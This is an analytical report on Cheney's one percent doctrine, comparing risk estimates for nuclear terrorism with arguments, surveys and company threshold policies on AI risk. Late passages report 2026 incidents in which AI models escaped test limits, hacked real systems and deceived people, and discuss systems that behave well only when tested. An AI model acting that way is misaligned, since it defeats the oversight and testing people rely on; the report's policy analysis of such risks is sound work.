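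Stern and Wiener propose extending the system of review to counter-terrorism, including preventive war. An expert body independent of the agencies under review would examine each proposal beforehand and its results afterwards. The National Security Council could house this body, and the UN Security Council could have its own staff. The reviews could stay secret, and the courts would have no role. This kind of analysis began at the Pentagon, where Robert McNamara made it a routine part of decisions as defence secretary in the 1960s. A 1995 Defense Department instruction still called for economic analysis, but only for purchases and other spending decisions, not for decisions about whether to start a war.

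The usual objection to review is that it causes delay, which may be fatal when terrorists have terrible weapons. Environmentalists likewise complain that reviews of safety rules cause "paralysis by analysis". Stern and Wiener reply that officials can prepare for likely cases in advance and shorten a review when a decision is urgent. They would demand a thorough review only where a mistake would do great harm. A good review can also save time later if it prevents a policy that the government would have to abandon. The objection hardly applies to Iraq, because Bush and Blair insisted that they had spent months on diplomacy before going to war.

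Enemies could also exploit the reviews. If a government could act only when its calculation favoured action, an enemy who understood the calculation could stay just below the threshold for action. Stern and Wiener therefore want governments to use the analysis without being bound by it.

Reviewers in late 2002 would have relied on the same intelligence as everyone else and started with high confidence that Iraq had the weapons. They would have overestimated that risk, but they could still have judged the risks of invading accurately, because doing so did not require knowing what Saddam was hiding. In January 2003, American intelligence analysts warned in two papers on the aftermath of his removal that building a democracy would be a long and turbulent process, that Iraq's communities might fight each other, and that al-Qaeda would probably use the war to step up its attacks.

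Some of the analysis existed, and the government went ahead anyway. A formal review would have made officials compare these warnings with the case for war and answer them. Even if that had not stopped the invasion, it might have led to a larger occupying force or a guard on the explosives. But a review office in the White House works for the president, and by the time those two papers were finished, Bush had already decided to act early in the year.

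## Can anyone tell a one percent threat from a much smaller one?

An office reviewing such decisions, or anyone applying Cheney's rule, would need to know how likely an attack was. His one percent referred to the chance of nuclear terrorism. Specialists have published many estimates of that chance, from near certainty within ten years to about one in a million per attempt. Scouras reviewed a sample of them in *Framing the Questions* and declined to add his own.

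### Where the numbers come from

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, relied on his own judgment. In a 2004 book he wrote that terrorists were "more likely than not" to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years, unless governments did much more to prevent it. Allison (2018) recalls in *Nuclear Terrorism*, an article looking back at the book, that he gave the odds because early readers told him Washington would ask for them. He bet sceptical colleagues $51 against their $49 that such an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he put the odds of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, based on his "gut", but none happened by then either.

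Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked 85 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world (*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, 2005). They included a former defence secretary and a former CIA director. Their answers averaged 16.4 percent over five years and 29.2 percent over ten. The medians were only 10 and 20 percent, because some very high answers pulled up the averages. About four in five thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

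Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected other writers' assessments of the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. George Willcoxon and colleagues, for example, warned in 2005 that Lugar's experts were not a random sample and that their answers might not represent the whole profession's views.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, broke the event into steps. In the worked example that Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, gives, two terrorist groups are capable of trying to get a bomb, and each has a 30 percent chance of trying in any year. That makes 0.6 attempts a year. A group has four ways to get a bomb or the material for one:

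| Route | Chance the group chooses it | Chance it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20 percent. Bunn then assumes a 40 percent chance that the group can make a working bomb and a 70 percent chance that it can deliver and detonate the bomb. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70). With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an explosion is 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. Bunn notes that the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence.

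Bunn calls these inputs plausible and invites readers who disagree to use their own. If every route were half as likely to work, and the group half as likely to make a working bomb, the ten-year figure would fall to eight percent. He also knew of only three to six real attempts in the previous fifteen years. If there were no others, he thinks each group's yearly chance of trying was 10 to 20 percent, which would lower the ten-year figure to between 11 and 21 percent.

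John Mueller also multiplies steps together, but gets a far lower probability. He counts twenty obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. Mueller and Stewart describe several in *The Terrorism Delusion*. The terrorists have to trust corrupt foreign collaborators, obtain and move closely guarded material, staff a machine shop with experts, and get a heavy, untested bomb into position, all without anyone noticing. If they have an even chance of overcoming each obstacle, their chance of overcoming all twenty is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Michael Levi, another security scholar, tried assumptions more favorable to the terrorists. With ten obstacles and an 80 percent chance of overcoming each, they succeed about one time in nine.

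Bunn's figure for a single attempt is more than 50,000 times Mueller's, and most of the numbers behind both are guesses. If Mueller is right about the twenty obstacles but the chance of overcoming each is 80 percent instead of 50, the chance of overcoming them all rises from one in a million to 1.2 percent. Nobody can say from experience which figure is better, because no known group has reached the later obstacles. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the obstacles are independent, but a group with the money and discipline to overcome one probably has better than average odds at the next.

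### What a quiet twenty years can show

The highest published estimate came from Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb. He put the risk at 20 percent a year, which Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog about nuclear weapons, called about ten times too high. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear bomb since then. We can calculate how likely that was if a given estimate was right.

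| Estimate | Probability of an attack | Chance of no attack if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20% a year | 1.4% over 19 years |
| Allison | 51% in each of two decades | 24% |
| Bunn | 3.4% a year | 50% over 20 years |
| Lugar (average) | 29.2% in ten years | 71% |
| One percent | 1% a year | 82% over 20 years |
| A tenth of one percent | 0.1% a year | 98% over 20 years |

Garwin's estimate was almost certainly too high. Allison defends his own by comparing it to a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time, which nobody would be surprised to see come up tails twice. Two decades without an attack don't refute him, as he says, but they do count against him. If a rival forecaster had put the chance at one percent a decade, someone who in 2004 thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour the rival's by about four to one.

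The forecasts in Lugar's survey are easier to defend. The experts put the chance of an attack within five years at 16 percent, and an event with that chance fails to happen about five times out of six. Five years without an attack would therefore not show that they were wrong, although Arms Control Wonk joked in 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the forecasts to prove valid.

The record is nearly useless for telling whether a threat stands at one percent or well below it, which is the question that matters to Cheney's rule. Twenty years without an attack are likely if the risk is one percent a year and only slightly more likely if it is a tenth of that. It would take about 330 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower figure by twenty to one.

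Allison also argues that governments may have lowered the odds. The United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, and more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material. If the probability of an attack really was 51 percent and such measures cut it to five, a decade without one doesn't count against the original forecast. But Allison made his second forecast after this work, and it was no lower. He thought that new dangers, including North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of American cooperation with Russia on nuclear security, had offset the gains.

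He admits that he may have slipped from analysis into advocacy, but says modest precautions are worth taking whether the chance is 51 percent or 15. Bunn argues similarly from a one percent chance over ten years. He estimates that an attack would do $4 trillion in damage, so even that chance means an expected loss of $4 billion a year. Both are right about putting better locks on uranium stores, but an official considering a war with a break-even probability of four percent needs to know whether the chance of an attack is above or below that figure.

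### Ten thousand leads

Estimates are much easier to check when there are many similar cases. Suppose investigators receive 10,000 leads, and an official believes each has a one percent chance of pointing to a real plot. If he is right, about 100 of the leads point to real plots. If the investigators follow up every lead and find five plots, the average lead had a 0.05 percent chance, and he overestimated it twentyfold. The investigators may have missed some plots, but his estimate would be right only if they had missed about 95, and some of those would probably have ended in attacks.

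The FBI's actual results were worse than this. In *Chasing Ghosts Talk*, a Brennan Center for Justice interview about a later book, Mueller estimated that the bureau's 5,000 leads a day had added up to more than ten million since 2001. The authorities had found fewer than 1,000 terrorists, including people who only wanted to fight abroad. That is less than one for every 10,000 leads, or less than 0.01 percent.

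Before the September 11 attacks, the FBI sorted its leads and dropped the weakest. Afterwards its director, Robert Mueller, ordered agents to follow up every one. In one case, someone in the Philippines emailed a threat to attack America unless it paid him $999,999,999, ending with a villain's laugh. The FBI got the Philippine authorities to visit the sender's parents. A senior FBI official answered "Unfortunately, yes" when John Mueller (no relation to the director) asked whether agents still had to chase leads like that.

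Some leads deserve much more effort than others, even if the average lead has only a 0.05 percent chance of being real. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 leads come from sources who have been right before, and that these include four of the five plots. Each of the 100 has a four percent chance of being real, while each of the other 9,900 has a chance of about 0.01 percent. The campfire report from Afghanistan belonged in the first group. Treating every lead as a one percent threat would mean doing too little about the first group and far too much about the rest.

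When real plots are this rare, even strong evidence can mislead. A test that flags every real plot and only one percent of innocent leads would flag the five plots along with about 100 innocent leads. A flagged lead would then have less than a five percent chance of being real, but an official told only that the test is 99 percent accurate would probably think the chance was much higher.

Officials made a similar mistake about the number of terrorists in the United States. A few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the FBI told Bush that there were 331 al-Qaeda operatives in the country. By 2002 intelligence officials were telling reporters that there were between 2,000 and 5,000. In a 2005 report, the FBI acknowledged that it had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country.

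### The Christmas alert of 2003

On 21 December 2003 Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, raised the national alert level from yellow to orange. He said that extremists abroad were expecting attacks that would "either rival, or exceed" those of September 2001 (quoted in Mueller and Stewart, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, 2011). Over Christmas, Air France cancelled six flights between Paris and Los Angeles at the US government's request.

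The journalist Aram Roston and The New York Times reported part of the reason years later. A software contractor in Nevada had told the CIA that he could decode messages hidden in broadcasts by the Qatari network Al Jazeera. The agency's technical staff believed him, and the CIA took the results, which seemed to include flight numbers, to the White House. The French, annoyed about the flights, asked a technology company to examine the broadcasts, and it concluded that the pictures could not have carried the messages. The CIA also came to believe that the messages had never existed. The contractor denied deceiving anyone.

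Frances Townsend, who worked on counter-terrorism at the White House, told Roston that hidden messages had not seemed impossible and that she did not regret acting on them. Her defence works if the chance was really one percent, but a one-in-a-million chance is not impossible either. If a hijacked airliner would kill 3,000 people, a one percent chance of that is an expected loss of 30 lives, which is well worth cancelling six flights to avoid. At one in a million, the government would have to cancel flights over more than 300 such warnings to save one life on average.

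Nobody had ever found a message of this kind, so officials had no past cases to estimate the chance from. But they could have asked outside engineers, as the French later did, whether a television picture could hold such a message, and cancelled the flights while they waited for the answer.

### How many attacks would the spending have to stop?

Mueller and Stewart's method of working backwards from the budget avoids guessing the probability of an attack. Their 2011 calculation applies it to the extra $75 billion a year in domestic security spending. They assume that older measures and a more alert public already cut the risk by 50 percent, and that the new spending cuts it by another 45 percentage points. They put the damage from a typical successful attack at $100 million, roughly what a car bomb in Times Square might have done in 2010. The break-even number is then:

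*$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year*

The 2011 article says that the new spending would have to prevent all 1,667 attacks. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) corrects this. The country would have to face 1,667 attacks a year if it had no security measures, and the new spending would have to stop 45 percent of them, or 750, which is about two a day. Mueller and Stewart consider their assumptions generous to the government, because they think the cheapest and most effective measures came first and because they leave out private spending, airport delays and the wars.

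Fewer attacks would be needed if each were larger. Attacks like the London bombings of 2005, at $5 billion each, would have to happen 33 times a year, and attacks on the scale of September 11, at $200 billion each, nearly once a year.

The main objection is that the rare extreme losses matter more than all the others together. If Bunn's 3.4 percent a year applied to a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, the new spending would be worth $76.5 billion a year (0.034 × 0.45 × $5 trillion) and would just pay for itself. With Mueller's odds, it would be worth almost nothing. The result therefore depends on whose odds of nuclear terrorism are right, which is the argument the calculation was supposed to avoid. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend on tracking nuclear material and on sting operations against smugglers rather than on general protection. Bunn,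 who fears a nuclear bomb far more than they do, also wants to start by securing the material.

They also look at what insurers charge. In 2009 the typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the chance of losing it below one in 30,000. This estimate is good evidence because the insurers had money at stake. But the government had promised to share the largest losses, so the premium is a poor guide to the chance of the worst attacks. Allison reports that the investor Warren Buffett would not let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism at any price.

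Another objection is that there were few attacks because the security worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were few plots even in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. When officials told the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest about plots they had secretly foiled, she asked for examples, even in general terms, and got none. The FBI had some suspects convicted of minor offences because it couldn't prove terrorism. None of those released in the United States turned up in a later terrorism case.

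These are good reasons to doubt that security stopped hundreds of attacks a year, but they can't show how many it did stop. Stewart said in the Brennan Center interview that the low death toll probably reflected both good policing and a weak threat.

Fear also adds to the losses from an attack. Of the estimated $200 billion in losses from the September 11 attacks, only about $50 billion was for lives and property. Most of the rest came from lost travel, interrupted business and psychological harm. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting each death from terrorism as twice as costly as an ordinary one. But even if every attack did twice the damage that Mueller and Stewart assume, the new spending would still have to stop one attack a day to be justified. Security measures and warnings can also add to the harm. By one estimate, airport delays caused 500 extra road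 deaths a year because people drove short distances instead of flying.

### Why warnings lean towards the worst

An official who can't check a small probability has to rely on whoever supplies it, and analysts, as Shlomo Brom observed about Iraq, protect themselves with bleak forecasts. Let *B* be the price an analyst pays for missing an attack, and *F* the price he pays for a false alarm. To protect himself, he should warn whenever the probability of an attack is above:

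*F / (F + B)*

If missing an attack would hurt an analyst 99 times as much as a false alarm, he should warn whenever the probability of an attack is above one percent. If it would hurt him 999 times as much, his threshold should be 0.1 percent. An official who hears the warning learns only that the probability is above the analyst's threshold, without knowing what that threshold is.

The same incentives affect politicians. The journalist James Fallows observed that politicians who support more security can never be proved wrong, because they can say the measures worked if no attack comes and that more were needed if one does. Outside experts also have reasons to exaggerate. Writing about Lugar's survey, Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal said that greater risk makes arms experts more prominent and their knowledge more valuable, and may bring them funding.

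Michael Sheehan, a senior New York police official, concluded in 2003 that al-Qaeda "was simply not very good." According to the journalist Christopher Dickey, his superiors did not really dispute this but worried that support for counter-terrorism would crumble if it got out, and everyone agreed that he should keep it to himself for a while. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer, recalls the advice given to people who thought of dissenting: "Say what you want at meetings," but "you are doing yourself no favors."

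Leaning towards the worst case can be sensible. American intelligence had underestimated al-Qaeda before September 2001, and missing a real bomb would be far worse than a false alarm. But only the official who chooses the response should allow for this. If the analyst raises a 0.1 percent chance to one percent because the stakes are high, and the official then treats one percent as a certainty for the same reason, together they exaggerate the threat a thousandfold.

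Officials could check estimates of small risks if analysts put a number on every warning and recorded the outcomes. About ten in every thousand warnings marked "one percent" should come true. If only one did, officials would know to divide the next such estimate by ten. Nobody can collect a thousand forecasts of nuclear terrorism, and estimates of catastrophe from AI have the same problem. But thefts of uranium and attempts to buy it happen more often than nuclear explosions, so forecasts of them are easier to test, and a forecaster who gets those wrong is unlikely to be right about a nuclear attack.

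## Does the case for acting on AI risk repeat Cheney's reasoning?

Some arguments for caution about artificial intelligence start from the same number as Cheney's rule. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers a deliberately minimal one with four premises:

1. Humanity will sooner or later build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody can be confident that this is more than a decade away, and there is at least a one percent chance of it within five years.
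2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could lose control of their future bit by bit.
4. Credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control deserve urgent research and precautions. Even a one percent chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to make the risk credible.

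Chappell concludes that AI risk deserves urgent research and precautionary measures. He doesn't say which measures, because he is only answering people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

His one percent is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills anyone. If superintelligence had a one percent chance of arriving, and a ten percent chance of destroying humanity if it did, the chance of extinction would be 0.1 percent. With about eight billion people alive, that is still an expected loss of about eight million lives, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

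A reader called fergusq disputed the first premise, arguing that any given decade has far less than a one percent chance of producing superintelligence. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and a century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one. Chappell replied that people in Lovelace's day should still have given rapid progress a better than one percent chance, even if they were almost sure it would hit an obstacle. A sceptic who rejects his premise has to be more than 99 percent sure that superintelligence won't arrive in the decade in question.

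Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, similarly argues from engineering that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a freezing night in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied seals for the booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in ten million.

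Challenger is an easy case because the precaution was to wait for warmer weather. A needless delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of the crew.

### How close is this to the doctrine?

Neither Chappell nor Price mentions Cheney, so the comparison is this report's own. All three think a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act, and that waiting for proof is a mistake. Price also puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger, as Bush and Blair put it on Saddam Hussein. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room accepts many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts some false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent.

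But an emergency room tests people with chest pains rather than operating on all of them. Chappell and Price likewise ask people to take the risk seriously and investigate it, which fits the stakes and investigation readings of Cheney's remark but not the literal one. Neither tells officials to treat a small chance as a certainty or claims that a small chance justifies every response. Price's threshold also varies with the size of the possible loss, so there is no sudden jump at one percent.

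His burden of proof could still be a problem, because no company could show that a new kind of AI has less than a one in ten million chance of ending in disaster, just as Iraq couldn't show that it had no weapons. This matters little if failing the test leads to more research, but a great deal if it leads to a ban.

A legal version of the argument comes closer to the doctrine. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states to regulate AI against the threat of extinction. In their view, the duty doesn't depend on the exact probability. They say only that experts generally agree the risk is not zero, which is an even lower threshold than one percent. But they call for regulation, which can be light or strict.

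### Does anyone know the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such numbers at all. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and again in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. A sound probability can come from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Predictions of an AI catastrophe have neither, so they are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

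Terrorism at least has a record of smaller attacks to extrapolate from. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe present systems, not the future ones people are worried about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a two percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does great harm by acting against its users' intentions, is more like the asteroid, because research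 can help show whether the risk is real.

Iraq's weapons were also a risk of this kind, since they either existed or didn't, and inspections were a way to find out. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, the best response to a one percent estimate is to improve the estimate. Chappell also calls for urgent research, so all three agree on at least part of the response.

Molly Hickman replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in the answer. Price adds that people have to use rough estimates when they cannot avoid a choice. An official who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to restrict AI.

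### What officials and experts estimate

Two recent surveys give numerical estimates of the danger. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) invited 350 American specialists and received answers from 111 between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government. The team recruited through professional networks and referrals, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey.

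Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts from around the world in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers.

| Survey | Event | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
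| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents said less than 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe within five years, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Each of 24 kinds of AI risk causes a catastrophe within five years, without new safeguards | 10% or more for 18 of the 24 |

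The highest figures are for events that might not kill anyone. AI could operate outside human control without doing much damage. Saeri and colleagues count an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or grave damage to something like democracy. The September 11 attacks would have qualified because they caused an estimated $200 billion in losses. If the 18 risks each had a ten percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe within five years would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the real figure should be lower. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

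Estimates of the chance of extinction are nearer to Cheney's one percent. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about three percent. Some insiders give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on controlling future systems at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than ten percent, according to Israel Hayom (2026).

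If the high estimates of AI risk are right, ordinary expected-value reasoning can justify expensive measures against it without relying on Cheney's doctrine.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents said less than one percent, about a quarter said five percent or more, and another quarter were too uncertain to say. Only 56 people gave definite answers both to this question and to the one about the actual risk. Of these, 61 percent, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their own limit, though some of them put the two in the same range.

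### What if AI turns out to be ordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to limiting who can have powerful AI, which some governments and campaigners want to do by, for example, requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. They expect AI to be an ordinary technology that spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. If so, such limits would leave the market to a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could expose everyone who relies on it. The limits would also keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems, while determined attackers trained their own. An official who thinks only about superintelligence will overlook these countervailing risks.

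In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, falls on companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They also expect restrictions to keep growing. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but rivals can match the best AI models within months. A government determined to stop the spread of such models would therefore need ever wider powers, and they want supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

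They would rather spend money on resilience, by finding weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids or by screening orders for biological materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Their argument is strong against restrictions that would do harm if AI is ordinary, but it also applies to their own policy. They want powerful models to be widely available if AI is ordinary, and they admit that, if they are wrong, this could unleash a superintelligence that nobody controls.

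*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, adds that a technology may not be ordinary even if its effects arrive gradually at first. The writer still thinks some of the policy conclusions it responds to may be right, because a country that slows its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks will be in more danger.

Events in 2026 have made misalignment look less speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a badly behaved system would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In July and August, after the survey of security specialists had closed, several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that in these incidents AI hacked without human help and deceived people. Some of the incidents happened during tests, where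 Narayanan and Kapoor would expect bad behaviour to be found. But the models reached systems outside the tests, so the safeguards around the tests had failed.

In a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that also discusses AI, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that spreading fear of hypothetical disasters can endanger humanity. He gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of a false alarm about a catastrophe that was itself catastrophic. He also says that people who fear AI wrongly assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate.

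Olle Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician, complains that Pinker has repeated the same misunderstandings since 2014. The usual worry is that AI will seek power because it is useful for achieving almost any goal, not because AI will want power for its own sake. This answers Pinker's point about domination but not his point about Iraq. The false alarm over Iraq was so harmful because it led to a war. A false alarm about AI could be just as bad if it led to an attack on another country, but if it led only to research and testing, it would waste money.

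### The plotter in Germany

Häggström takes the danger from AI seriously, but his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* includes a thought experiment about where reasoning from small chances of catastrophe can lead. Torres quotes it in *Is Existential Risk a Useless Category?* The head of the CIA tells the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one in a million chance of succeeding. A president who compares the expected deaths may decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

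If the president counts only people alive today, a one in a million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000, far fewer than the more than 80 million people who live in Germany. He gets a different answer if he counts everyone who might ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, on this basis, a minuscule cut in the chance of extinction can matter more than saving a million lives. If extinction would prevent the births of a hundred trillion people, a one in a million chance of it is an expected loss of 100 million lives, which is more than the population of Germany.

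Unlike Cheney, Häggström's president uses the right probability, but the stakes are so large that they outweigh almost any harm he could do. At higher probabilities, this is true even without counting future people. A two percent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 160 million, about twice the population of Germany, and many estimates of the danger from AI are at least two percent.

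Häggström argues that destroying Germany would probably increase the risk of a nuclear war that ends humanity by more than one in a million, so the attack would add more risk than it removed. He doubts, however, that every leader would understand this. In the end he holds that nobody may do certain things, however much is at stake.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, replies in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that the example is an old objection to judging actions only by their consequences. People can care about future generations without judging actions that way. He adds that the real estimates aren't tiny, and the philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century at one in six. Price gives a similar answer to "Pascal's mugging", the problem that someone can make even a tiny probability seem decisive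 by claiming enormous enough stakes.

Chappell's argument is a good defence of taking AI risk seriously, since it works without counting people who aren't yet born. But it gives the president no reason not to bomb Germany, because a higher probability strengthens the case for bombing. As in Luban's torture example, using the right probability isn't enough, and some responses have to be ruled out on other grounds.

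### Is AI like terrorism?

Pinker draws only a general lesson from Iraq. The more detailed comparison that follows is again an editorial one.

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill people. The nearest equivalent is a terrorist or hostile government that uses AI to make weapons, and 72 percent of the security specialists ranked hostile misuse among the three greatest AI threats to American security. By contrast, developers can examine and retrain an AI system that does harm nobody intended, and testing it more carefully won't provoke it to retaliate. But rival companies and governments react to each other, so a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

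A deceptive system would be more like a hostile state. If it behaves well only when tested, like a country that hides its weapons where inspectors never look, passing more of the same tests offers little reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They answer that developers can look inside the system, an advantage the inspectors in Iraq lacked, though how much it helps depends on the system's design.

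Much of the evidence about Iraq was secret, so outsiders couldn't check it. Researchers publish a great deal about AI, and several organisations reported the 2026 incidents themselves. But some of the specialists surveyed complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what companies tell it. If they are right, officials are in much the same position as Powell was with Curveball.

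The proposed responses to AI risk differ from Cheney's more than the evidence does. A government can stop funding research or repeal a testing rule, but it cannot undo an invasion. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An order like that does harm while it lasts, but the government can lift it. In the institute's survey, which closed shortly before the suspension, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

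Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will keep any new powers permanently. But American restrictions on encryption software eventually ended, after court rulings and a change of policy. Waiting can also be irreversible with AI, unlike in Iraq in March 2003, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Proposals to use force against AI projects most resemble the invasion of Iraq, since force would add the dangers of war to those of AI.

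The interests involved are also more mixed than before the Iraq war, when they mostly favoured alarm. Warnings about AI can bring researchers funding, and the editors of the journal *Nature*, whom Price criticises, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. But companies with products to sell also profit from reassurance, so warnings from their own staff deserve some extra weight. Hubinger gave his estimate minutes after news broke that a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

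### Limited rules for now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be only one or two years away. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", because rules can destroy economic value, often backfire, and bind people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He rejects the attitude that "no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake", mainly because it leads to a backlash.

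Amodei's position is nearly the opposite of Cheney's rule, because he matches the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. He wants companies to take voluntary precautions and governments to pass limited rules while everyone learns more. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will be necessary later, but only if there is better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and the danger is specific enough for lawmakers to write rules for it. He also has an interest in keeping the rules light, since his company would have to obey them.

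Bush's objection to waiting for final proof applies here too. If AI improves quickly, the evidence may arrive too late to act on. Amodei's approach is less likely to lead to that delay if governments decide beforehand what evidence would be enough and have the stronger measures ready. Deciding beforehand would also protect against the opposite mistake of accepting too little evidence, which American analysts made in 2002 when they dismissed Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes as a cover story.

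## What happens when a threshold triggers action on AI?

Some AI companies already set thresholds in advance and act when an estimate or test result passes one. The mildest response is an extra filter on a chatbot, and the harshest that anyone has seriously proposed is an air strike on a data centre. If the estimate is wrong, the filter wastes a little money, but the air strike could start a war.

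### When nobody can rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon of mass destruction, but it had not shown that the model could do so. The protections made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests about such weapons. Two months later OpenAI classed a new product as "High" in biological capability as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm.

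OpenAI has since described this as a general practice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A low score on its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. Users may later find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did, so OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. These choices make false positives more likely and false negatives less likely.

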